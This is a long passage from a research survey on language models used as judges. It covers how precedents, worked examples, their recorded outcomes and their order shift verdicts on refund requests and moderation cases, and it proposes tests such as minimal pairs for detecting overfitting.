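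In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), judges preferred one model's answers to another's about as often with examples as without. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own answers to those of the version without chat training 84.9% of the time with examples and 83.5% without them. Individual verdicts may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in these rates.

Current judges have less room for improvement than GPT-4 had in 2023, at least on easy questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 16 judges but doesn't test the effect of examples. The median judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places in 9% of cases on the questions from Zheng and colleagues' study, and in 17% on a harder test. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on the harder questions. Examples could probably still improve consistency most in borderline cases.

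The table separates what each study measured.

| Study | What changes in the prompt | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* | Full policy or past decisions | Yes | Between judges, and between the two inputs |
| Mazzoni and Failla | Rules, precedents or both | Yes | No |
| Mishra and colleagues | Codebook, examples or both | Yes | No |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Examples added | Not in the order-swap test | When answers swap places |
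| Jayarao and colleagues | Examples, rubric or reasoning | Yes | For reasoning only |
| *Who judges the judges?* | Examples added | Yes | Not for the effect of examples |

Majumdar and colleagues' two inputs produced similar scores but different verdicts, as did Palla and colleagues' two prompt styles. On the posts that Bluesky had labeled, Gemma 4's F1 score was 0.92 with the full policy and 0.91 with past decisions, but the model gave only 82.4% of the posts the same label in both conditions. Many of the changes were between related labels, such as two kinds of sexual content, but 27 posts went from safe to violating when past decisions replaced the full policy. Humans judged 22 of those posts to be safe.

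None of these studies adds decided cases to a full policy and then measures how often a panel of judges agrees. The five judges in He and colleagues' study often disagreed on Anthropic's principles, so they would be a good panel for this test. The test would also need reference answers, because the judges could agree more often just by becoming stricter.

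## How the outcomes and facts of past cases move a verdict

The experiments that compared policy text with past cases added or removed a precedent's facts and its recorded outcome together. Yao and colleagues studied AI judges that decide refund and insurance requests. They changed the facts and the outcome separately, while keeping the policy text and the target case the same.

### Sixty-five borderline requests

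A case writer paraphrased nine public policies into five or six numbered criteria each. The policies include Steam's refund rules, eBay's money-back guarantee, Apple's warranty, Southwest's refund policy and the US tax agency's rules for waiving penalties. The writer then drafted 310 requests meant to be close calls. The main judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided each request four times without precedents. The 65 requests it approved one, two or three times became the targets.

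Four decisions are a rough filter. A request that the judge approves only one time in ten has a 34% chance of passing, so some of the 65 are probably not very close calls.

For each target, the writer made six near-copies by changing one to five facts. Under the policy, three deserve approval and three deserve denial. As a check, three people used the policy text to judge 20 of the 390 near-copies without seeing the writer's verdicts, and their consensus matched the writer's verdict on all 20.

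Yao and colleagues showed the judge either the three approvable near-copies or the three deniable ones. In each set, the precedents all ended with "APPROVE", all ended with "DENY", or had no outcome, which made six conditions. A seventh condition had no precedents. They ran each condition six times per target, for 390 verdicts per condition.

### A refund for a co-op game

One target concerns Steam, the online game store run by Valve. The paraphrased policy guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours. Other requests are reviewed and may be granted. The customer bought a survival game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. They want a refund because an update removed the online co-op mode that the store page had advertised.

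The three near-copies in which the refund can be denied repeat the complaint about the co-op mode. In one, the customer wants a refund for in-game currency in a game not made by Valve, which the policy excludes. In another, the customer has been banned from the game for cheating, which forfeits the refund. In the third, the customer bought the game 200 days ago and has played it for 120 hours.

Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the target in one of six runs. It never approved the target when it saw the three near-copies recorded as DENY, but did so in all six runs when the same near-copies were recorded as APPROVE. In one of these six runs, it wrote that, "as in similar past cases", the loss of the advertised mode was a valid ground for a discretionary refund.

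At least two of those past approvals contradict the policy. The judge had the policy in the same prompt but still cited the cases as support.

### Six approval rates

These are DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 targets:

| Outcome recorded on the precedents | Approvable precedents | Deniable precedents |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

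Without precedents, it approved 55.1%.

The outcome effect is the change in approval when the recorded outcomes switch from DENY to APPROVE, averaged over the two columns:

½[(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = ½(38.5 + 44.9) = 41.7 points.

The facts effect is the change when approvable precedents replace deniable ones and neither set has outcomes:

33.1 − 59.2 = −26.1 points,

or −26.2 before rounding. The 95% intervals are 31.3 to 52.0 for the outcome effect and −40.0 to −12.8 for the facts effect. Each effect had the same sign under all nine policies.

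Denials account for most of the outcome effect. Compared with precedents that have no outcome, three denials lower approval by 29.0 points on average, while three approvals raise it by 12.7.

The facts effect is more surprising, because facts that deserve approval push the verdict toward denial, and facts that deserve denial push it toward approval. In a store without errors, the two effects therefore partly cancel. Approval was 44.1% with correctly recorded approvals and 28.7% with correctly recorded denials, a difference of only 15.4 points. An experiment that swapped whole, correctly decided cases would have shown this difference but not the two larger effects behind it.

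Both correctly recorded sets, one of three denials and one of three approvals, also lowered DeepSeek's approval rate from the 55.1% it reached without precedents. Even the approvals lowered it by 11 points. A company that gave this judge an accurate record of past decisions could therefore find that the judge refuses more borderline customers, whether the retrieved cases are approvals or denials.

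The result model of precedent accounts for part of the pattern. If the store refunded a customer with a cheating ban, an otherwise identical customer without a ban has a stronger case, so the precedent binds the store to refund them too. If it refused a customer who had played for 40 minutes, it must refuse one who has played for three hours. Both precedents are wrongly recorded, and wrongly recorded sets produced the highest and lowest rates, 73.6% and 5.6%.

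Correctly recorded near-copies of this kind do not bind, because each has a deciding feature that the target lacks. A judge that followed the result model would decide as if it had no precedents, but DeepSeek approved 11 to 26 points less often with them than without. The result model also doesn't cover precedents without outcomes, where the effect of the facts appears on its own.

### Why approvable precedents lower approval

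Yao and colleagues first checked which set of facts was responsible. In a later run, they added a condition in which the judge's search for past cases returned none. Compared with this empty search, approvable precedents without outcomes lowered approval by 22.3 points. Deniable ones raised it by 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the effect of the facts therefore comes from the approvable precedents.

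One possible reason is that the judge uses the precedents to infer what the target lacks. If the customers in three precedents played for less than two hours, a customer who played for three hours stands out as over the limit. This can be a sensible way to read past cases, but it may also lead the judge to hold a missing feature against the target when the policy allows approval without it, as Steam's review does.

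The other possibility is a contrast bias, in which the judge applies a stricter standard when the neighboring cases are approvable, regardless of what the target case lacks. Similarly, a decent essay may get a lower mark when it is graded after three excellent ones.

The facts effect does more than correct a lenient judge. The three people who checked the near-copies also judged 40 of the targets. They would have approved 19 and denied 20, and they wanted more information about one. A correction would show up mainly on the requests they would deny, but the effect was −23.3 points on those and −24.6 on the requests they would approve. Approvable precedents therefore moved the judge away from the human answer on requests that people would approve.

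The groups are too small to show that the effect is equally strong in both. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −25.2 to 23.5 points.

The human verdicts also can't distinguish inference from contrast, since both predict fewer approvals even where people would approve. A decisive test would need precedents that merit approval without revealing anything the target case lacks. In the Steam case, they would have to qualify for a refund under some rule other than the two-hour limit. Such precedents should have no effect if the judge is inferring what the target lacks, but should still lower approval if it has a contrast bias.

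### Precedents made for another request

A second experiment came closer to that test. Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek each target with its own near-copies and, in separate conditions, with the near-copies of another target under the same policy. The customer who lost the co-op mode would then be judged next to three versions of a different Steam request. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

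| | Target's own near-copies | Another request's near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome effect | +42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | +9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) |
| Facts effect | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) |

The effect of past cases' outcomes shrank by about four fifths, and its interval reaches zero. The effect of their facts shrank by about a quarter, which could be due to chance.

Copying may explain why near-copies have so much more influence. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes language models copying the label of an example that closely resembles the input. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models copied reliably with four exact repeats but not with one. Three near-copies with the same outcome are similar to those repeats.

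The experiment still did not separate inference from contrast. For 52 of the 65 targets, every approvable precedent borrowed from the other request relied on a rule that the target's own approvable near-copies also used, so the borrowed precedents could reveal the same gap. For most of the other 13 targets, only some of the borrowed precedents relied on such a rule.

When the precedents are near-copies of another request, the published averages imply that three correctly recorded approvals would leave the target about 7 points less likely to be approved than three correctly recorded denials would. When the precedents are near-copies of the target itself, the averages imply a gap of about 17 points in the expected direction, with approvals making approval more likely. Each gap is the sum of the outcome effect and the average facts effect in the conditions that show outcomes.

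That reversal is small and has no separate confidence interval, so it could be due to chance. It matters because the past cases in a real store are seldom edited copies of the target. Yao and colleagues did not test precedents retrieved from a natural stream of requests. Such precedents may resemble the target less than edited copies of it do, but more than edited copies of another request do.

A third kind of precedent, clear approvals and denials under the same policy that DeepSeek had drafted, had an outcome effect of 15 to 23 points and a facts effect of about −30 points. These tests used fictional policies, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 9 and −22 points for the public policies.

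### Other judges, reasoning and clear cases

Judges other than DeepSeek also show the outcome effect. Yao and colleagues also wrote policies for six fictional retailers and insurers, which no model could have seen in training, and tested three judges on 34 borderline requests. DeepSeek drafted the near-copies for this set, and its verdicts served as the correct outcomes.

| Judge | Outcome effect, fictional policies | Outcome effect, public policies | Facts effect, public policies |
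|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +53.7 | +41.7 | −26.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +31.2 | +32.7 | −21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +30.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

All three are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may respond less to recorded outcomes. When DeepSeek could think before answering, the outcome effect on the fictional policies was 37.5 points, compared with 55.1 in a paired run without thinking. But thinking also made the judge stricter: its approval rate without precedents fell from 54.4% to 25.0%. A judge that already denies most requests has less room to deny more, so the added strictness could explain part of the reduction.

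The outcome effect was similar, between 40.8 and 46.3 points, whether the precedents came in a user's message, in the model's own earlier turn or in a search tool's results.

The targets were chosen to be borderline, so the results for them may not apply to clear cases. Yao and colleagues also tested 72 requests from outside the selection, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. The outcome effect was 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 for the original targets in the same test. On requests that the judge always denied without precedents, it was −0.3. However, all the precedents in this test came from another request, and such precedents have little influence even on borderline targets.

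Luna's results suggest that near-copies can change verdicts in clearer cases too. Without precedents, Luna gave the same verdict in all six runs on 45 of the 65 public-policy targets. On those 45, switching the outcomes of the target's own near-copies changed approval by 27.2 points. Six matching verdicts don't prove that a case is clear, but one might have expected such consistent verdicts to change little.

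The recorded outcomes of past cases may matter less when the judge can calculate the answer from the policy. In 24 cases that needed one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without precedents, 93.8% with correctly recorded outcomes and 81.2% with reversed outcomes. The gap between correct and reversed outcomes could be due to chance, but precedents with reversed outcomes did not make the judge less accurate than having no precedents.

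### Anchoring and contrast in AI judges

Other research has found that earlier judgments can shift a verdict toward or away from them. Psychologists use "anchoring" for a shift toward a previously seen value and "contrast" for a shift away from earlier items.

Anchoring appears when the judge sees an earlier verdict on the target itself, which is the extreme case of a near-copy. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 sort 441 texts into three categories. The texts came from a company's system for checking whether messaging campaigns comply with its rules. Among texts that an older classifier had judged correctly, GPT-4.1 also judged 167 correctly on its own. When the prompt reported a wrong earlier verdict, it switched to that verdict on 17 of them, or 10.18%. Among texts that the older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected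 21.62% on its own but only 11.26% when shown the classifier's verdict.

Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier scored below the pass mark. They chose the earlier scores at random, so these contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight models still gave lower scores with the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points.

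Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the average loss of accuracy on the campaign texts but did not reduce the shift when the model scored a summary. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased that shift from 0.43 to 0.63 points. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that feedback from a previous judge raised scores in every configuration it covers, including those with Jev, the model that gained most from precedents in Mazzoni and Failla's tests.

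Contrast is more common when the earlier items differ from the target. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had models rate batches of search results for relevance. The batches ended with the same documents but began with either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rated the shared documents lower after highly relevant ones, an effect called threshold priming that earlier research had found in human assessors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed this effect only in the shortest batches and a slight opposite effect in the longest.

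More recent models show a similar pattern. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in each of 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Up to 3.4 of these 6.4 points could be an artifact, because each accepted proposal leaves one fewer strong proposal in the rest of the batch. But when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that estimates each proposal's quality separately, an acceptance still made Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to accept the next proposal.

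Proposals in a batch are more like another request's precedents than like near-copies, and the shift is in the same direction as the reversal implied in Yao and colleagues' second experiment. Yao and colleagues also tested for contrast without any retrieved cases, by having DeepSeek decide three clear requests and then the target in the same conversation. Approval of the target was 9.4 points lower after three approvable requests than after three deniable ones, but the interval for the difference (−26.8 to 5.4) includes zero.

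The largest study of accumulated history, *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), is harder to classify. It tested 12 models on code review, content moderation and the healthiness of meals. Each model judged items alone and after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The history changed the model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons, and the shift was about twice as large on items where the model's verdicts had varied most. The effect was about the same with 5 earlier answers as with 50.

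Temkit says verdicts shift toward those in the history, an effect called anchoring, but the study's formula and examples show many shifts in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, called a comment that a company "is terrible" inappropriate in all ten runs, then appropriate in all ten after a history of mostly negative verdicts. The study is good evidence that history shifts verdicts, but not that it causes anchoring. Temkit's remedy, a fresh conversation for every item, works for shifts in either direction, but it doesn't help with precedents, because the operator puts those in the prompt on purpose.

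### When to follow a near-identical precedent

Courts let earlier outcomes influence later ones, so it is not a fault in itself for an AI judge to do the same. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not, whereas professional judges in the same experiment responded to sympathy. Whether GPT-4o's response or the judges' is better depends on what the precedent has in common with the new case.

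In an invented version of the Steam case, a reviewer last week refunded another customer who had also bought the game nine days earlier, played it for three hours and lost the co-op mode. The policy leaves such requests to the reviewers, so it permits either verdict, and following the earlier verdict provides the consistency that precedents are meant to give. If the company treats past reviews as binding, the judge should approve the second request every time, and an outcome effect of 42 points would be too small.

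The near-copies in the experiment are different, because the case writer changed facts that matter to the outcome. One customer was refused because of a cheating ban, which is no reason to refuse a customer without one, so a careful judge would distinguish the precedent. But adding correct denials to the deniable precedents lowered DeepSeek's approval rate from 59.2% to 28.7%. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since a few near-copies fall under discretionary rules, and a judge can learn from those denials how strict the reviewers are, though not from a denial based on a cheating ban.

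A judge also errs when it follows a precedent whose outcome contradicts the written criteria. Yao and colleagues tried having a model re-decide stored cases before showing them. This guards against wrong outcomes, but the judge can still follow a correctly decided case that differs from the current one in a way that matters.

Agreement between runs does not reveal any of these errors. When approvable precedents were wrongly recorded as DENY, DeepSeek approved only 5.6% of requests, so two runs on the same request would agree at least 89% of the time on average.

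A more useful check is to judge each target with and without its precedents. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that ratings of the same answer changed once the judge could see its peers, and suggests rating the answer blind first and then reporting whether the added context changes the result. In borderline cases, a single blind verdict could be due to chance, so the operator would need several. If the precedents change the usual verdict, a person can check whether those precedents share the target's deciding features or only most of its wording.

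## Overfitting to surface features of the examples

A model overfits in training when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. An AI judge can make much the same mistake with the examples in its prompt, even though reading them doesn't change its weights. It overfits when the examples lead it to base its verdict on features that they share with the case it is judging but that don't matter under the policy.

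Suppose the judge gets four worked examples with the clause on breaking into property. The two violations are replies about opening the padlocks on a neighbor's shed and a colleague's locker. The two compliant replies are a bread recipe and an explanation of the tides. The policy team chose the violations because they concern another person's lock, but they are also the only replies that mention locks. The judge could therefore match all four verdicts by checking who owns the property or just by looking for locks.

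A judge that looks for locks would wrongly flag the hobbyist's padlock reply and wrongly clear advice on unscrewing the hinges of a neighbor's shed. It would still correctly flag advice on opening a padlock on a neighbor's shed, so a test made up only of those cases would not reveal the error.

### What examples convey

Examples show a judge how facts map to outcomes, and therefore what a clause means. They also show the format of an answer, the possible labels, how common each label is and what kind of text to expect, but these features don't explain the clause.

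*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the mapping from inputs to labels matters by giving the examples random labels. It used six language models, each with two methods of scoring answers, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Performance fell more with other changes. It dropped by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when the example texts came from an unrelated source, and by 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words and the model predicted the label directly.

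A judge can therefore improve when given examples even if it learns nothing from them about the clause. Recorded outcomes can still do harm, however. Random labels push judgments in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. Yao and colleagues instead gave all the precedents in a prompt the same outcome, and found that it had a large effect on borderline requests.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a harsher test that reversed every label in the examples, so positive film reviews were labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the reversed examples, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM models followed them less after instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written instructions.

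Some newer small models fall in between. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that Llama 3.1 8B judged 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight examples with correct labels and 47.4% after eight with reversed labels, so it followed the reversed labels about half the time. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks, so size is not the only factor.

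Policies often depart from ordinary usage, so a policy team needs a judge that can learn unusual mappings. But such a judge can also learn the wrong mapping if the examples fit more than one.

### When several features fit the examples

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built prompts with 16 examples each, in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one version, every text with label 1 was a positive film review and every text with label 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the model on texts where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

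For a feature h, they measured

h-accuracy = (test items on which the model's label matches h) / (all test items).

The two features predict opposite verdicts on every test item, so their scores add up to 1. If a judge's verdicts match "mentions locks" on seven of ten such items, they match "another person's property" on the other three.

One task asked whether a second sentence follows from a first. In some prompts, the right answer also matched the type of text (government documents or fiction). Davinci, an original GPT-3 model, followed the type of text on 87.9% of the test items. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, did so on 28.7%, but it followed another irrelevant feature, whether the two sentences shared their words, on 39.2%. The task closest to moderation used online comments labeled for toxicity, and there neither model clearly relied on toxicity more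 than on features such as length or the religion mentioned.

These are old models, and the prompts contained no instructions and used only "0" and "1" as labels. An AI judge that reads a clear clause has far more information than these models had. The test is more relevant to vague clauses, where the judge depends on the examples to learn which feature matters.

### The balance and order of outcomes

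How often an outcome appears among the examples, and where it appears, can sway a judge even if it hasn't learned a wrong feature. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four labeled film reviews and asked it to label others. The model favored the label that was more common in the prompt (majority-label bias) and the labels near the end (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. With three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labeled nearly 90% of reviews negative. With one set of four examples, changing only the order moved accuracy between 54.3% and 93.4%.

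Much of this was a change of operating point. For one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive at the usual cutoff of 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and correcting for it. The corrected score for each label ℓ is

q(ℓ) = p(ℓ) / p₀(ℓ),

where p is the model's probability for the real text and p₀ its probability for "N/A". One prompt gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. A review that the model rates 60% positive then gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the verdict changes to negative.

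The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but it suits an AI judge poorly. An empty chatbot reply complies with a ban on break-in instructions, so the judge shouldn't rate compliance and violation as equally likely. An operator could still compare the judge's probabilities for an empty reply across different sets of examples, since a difference would show that the examples shift the verdict.

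Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples. On film reviews, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others were close to chance. Good orders did not carry over between models. One order that gave 88.7% with a version of GPT-2 gave 51.6% with a smaller version.

Example order has a smaller effect in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on models that included GPT-5 Nano and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for changing the examples. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders of a fixed set on labeled test items was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy. An operator can't choose the order of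 retrieved precedents this way, because the precedents change with each item being judged.

Label balance can still matter a lot. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos, and changed only the judge's four examples. Human reviewers, with another model settling their disagreements, accepted 113 of 200 answers (56.5%) in one collection.

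| Examples | Judge accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 31.5% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 41.0% |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 34.5% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 36.5% |

The set with three accepted answers pushed the acceptance rate almost 30 points above the human rate, and in a second collection it raised the rate by 19.5 points. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that skewed examples can make this judge too lenient but not too strict. That conclusion is based on only one skewed set in each direction, and the lenient set also had a different mix of question types. Yao and colleagues' main judge responded more strongly to recorded denials than to approvals, so the direction of the effect probably varies between judges.

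With the first balanced set, the judge accepted almost the same share of answers as the humans but was wrong on 41% of them, more than with the lenient set (last column of the table). Balancing the examples corrected how often the judge accepted answers but did not make it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

### When more examples lower performance

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics with up to eight examples. These are some of their F1 scores:

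| Model | No examples | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.866 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.820 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.635 | 0.781 |

Two examples can show at most two of the four topics, which may explain part of the drop for Llama 3.3. It doesn't explain why eight examples, enough for two per topic, still hurt both Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The choice of examples may have contributed. When Ahmad and colleagues put a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy in one collection ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five draws of the example. The first draw suggested a gain of 16 points over no example, but the average gain was 6 points and could have been due to chance.

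*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when models classified software requirements. Too many relevant examples lowered the performance of some models, and the best number of examples varied from model to model.

Examples can also hurt models that reason before answering. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that worked solutions lowered these models' accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions, even when the models had learned to reason from solutions in the same style. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that eight retrieved solutions rarely helped strong models and mostly taught them the answer format. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, says that examples can limit how long a model reasons about a hard problem. An AI judge whose examples are all one-line verdicts might likewise reason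 too little about a borderline case.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) attributes it to both length and distraction, and found that accuracy recovered with fewer of its long examples. But *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that the first example caused 86% to 100% of the loss in three small models that read images and text, so length is very unlikely to be the cause there.

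Examples help more when they supply missing information, and a vague clause, unlike most mathematics problems, doesn't contain everything needed to decide its borderline cases. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out from the prompt how a set of fruit names was connected. GPT-6.1 Terra, answering without written reasoning, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. Current models can thus learn a good deal from examples, which is a reason to test the effect for each clause and judge.

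### Human annotators copy patterns too

Training people with examples carries a similar risk. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 collections of test questions, most of them for reading comprehension. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a collection shared one wording pattern, and about 61% of the workers' questions repeated it. For questions on the duration of events, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

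Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without examples in two collections, and the pattern was much rarer in those written without them. More examples did not necessarily help, since several collections in which workers used the pattern more often than the instructions did had relatively many examples.

The workers were writing questions, so the study doesn't show that moderators copy verdicts in the same way. But its results illustrate how a test can hide overfitting. When the researchers trained a small language model only on questions with the common pattern, its average F1 score was 55.9 on test questions with that pattern and 42.2 on the rest. If a policy team writes both the worked examples and the test cases, the two sets may share wording patterns, and a judge that relies on those patterns will score well on the test cases.

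### Distinguishing precedents by deciding features

To avoid overfitting, a judge has to recognize which differences between two cases matter. Zhang and colleagues found that models could list every difference between two trade-secret cases but seldom identified exactly the significant ones. They also tested an intermediate step, which helps show where the difficulty lies.

The model received one difference between two cases and had to answer two questions. The first was whether a lawyer could emphasize the difference because nothing in the other case supports the same legal concern. The second was whether the opposing lawyer could downplay it because something else in the other case does support that concern. A difference is significant only if the first answer is yes and the second is no. Both answers can be yes because one fact may bear on several concerns.

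The five reasoning models got both answers right for 65% to 92% of differences, with GPT-5 scoring highest. Reasoning mattered a great deal. One version of Qwen3 scored 79% with reasoning, and another scored 30% without it. Guessing would give 25%.

Models seem to do poorly on whole cases partly because they have trouble keeping track of the whole analysis, not only because errors on single differences accumulate. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight relevant differences. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight right in 0.92⁸ = 51% of pairs, but no model exceeded 34% on whole cases. This comparison is rough because the tasks used different case pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe one error in which a model overlooked a second route by which a fact supported the same legal issue.

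In the intermediate task, GPT-5 used 45% more reasoning tokens on wrong answers than on right ones, so long reasoning is not evidence that a judge has distinguished a precedent well.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of judicial tasks, tests something closer to an AI judge's work than comparing ready-made factors. The model must pick the pertinent cases from a retrieved set, which requires separating leading precedents from cases that only look similar.

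### How to diagnose overfitting

An operator can begin by listing the features that all the flagged examples share and the cleared ones lack. In the lock-picking prompt, these include "mentions locks" as well as "another person's property". The next step is to write minimal pairs, which are two targets that differ in only one feature. Starting from a reply about the neighbor's padlocked shed, the operator changes the owner, the lock or both:

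| Target | Change | Correct verdict | Verdict of a judge that looks for locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock on the neighbor's shed | None | Violation | Violation |
| Padlock on the user's own shed | Deciding feature | Compliant | Violation |
| Hinges on the neighbor's shed | Surface feature | Violation | Compliant |
| Hinges on the user's own shed | Both | Compliant | Compliant |

The judge's verdict should change when only the deciding feature changes, and stay the same when only the surface feature does. A person has to check each edit against the policy. For example, removing the numbers from a list of steps changes the surface, but removing the steps may make the advice useless and so change the right verdict.

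The operator then runs every pair several times with the examples and without them, because a judge may already be biased before it sees any example. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false sources and dates to pairs of answers and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored answers marked as new or written by an expert, and their explanations did not acknowledge these cues. Changing the feature and checking whether the verdict changes is therefore a more reliable test than reading the judge's stated reasons.

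In a hypothetical test of 40 pairs that differ only in surface features, a judge's usual verdicts differ on 4 pairs (10%) without examples and 12 pairs (30%) with them, so the examples account for an increase of 20 percentage points. If the judge also stops reacting to changes of owner, it has probably replaced the deciding feature with a surface feature. If it still reacts to them, it may be using both.

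A reordering test gives the judge the same examples in several orders. The operator should count changed verdicts as well as measure accuracy, since equally accurate prompts can produce different verdicts. Another test shuffles the labels among the examples. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge is probably taking the format from the examples and little else. A large change shows that the judge uses the labels, but it could do so without understanding the clause, as Jev's success with arbitrary codes showed.

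Clauses without examples are another control. Suppose the policy also has a clause on medical advice, and all the break-in violations in the prompt are long replies with numbered steps. Adding those examples should not change verdicts on medical replies. If the judge starts flagging first-aid instructions with numbered steps, it is responding to the format. If it flags more medical replies of every kind, it has probably become stricter overall. Some of that added strictness may be a reasonable guess about how strict the policy's authors are, so a person should review the changed verdicts.

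### Evidence for the proposed remedies

A prompt can include matched pairs, such as the reply about the neighbor's shed labeled a violation and the same reply about the user's own shed labeled compliant. Because both cases involve a lock, its presence can't explain why the verdicts differ. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how such pairs affect the number of examples a learner needs. The intuition is that a small difference between two cases helps explain why their labels differ. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (2026) adds that the pairs help locate the boundary between labels. Both papers study idealized learning algorithms, so they support the idea but don't show that a language model will draw the right lesson.

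*Contrast Matters* (2026) comes closer, because it trains language models to use examples. It argues that mixing more and less similar examples in one prompt discourages blind copying. On some of its tasks, however, training worked just as well when some prompts had only random examples and others had only similar ones.

Si and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Their ambiguous examples fit both the standard feature, which the task is meant to test (such as toxicity), and an alternative feature, such as length or topic. They replaced half of these examples with ones that separate the two features, and compared this with other ways to point a model to the intended feature. The average h-accuracies for text-davinci-002 are below.

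| Prompt | Standard feature intended | Alternative feature intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 59.1% | 30.5% |
| Half the examples separate the features | 68.5% | 51.6% |
| Label words that name the feature | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| Instruction that names the feature | 71.3% | 54.7% |
| Explanation after each example | 66.0% | 64.3% |

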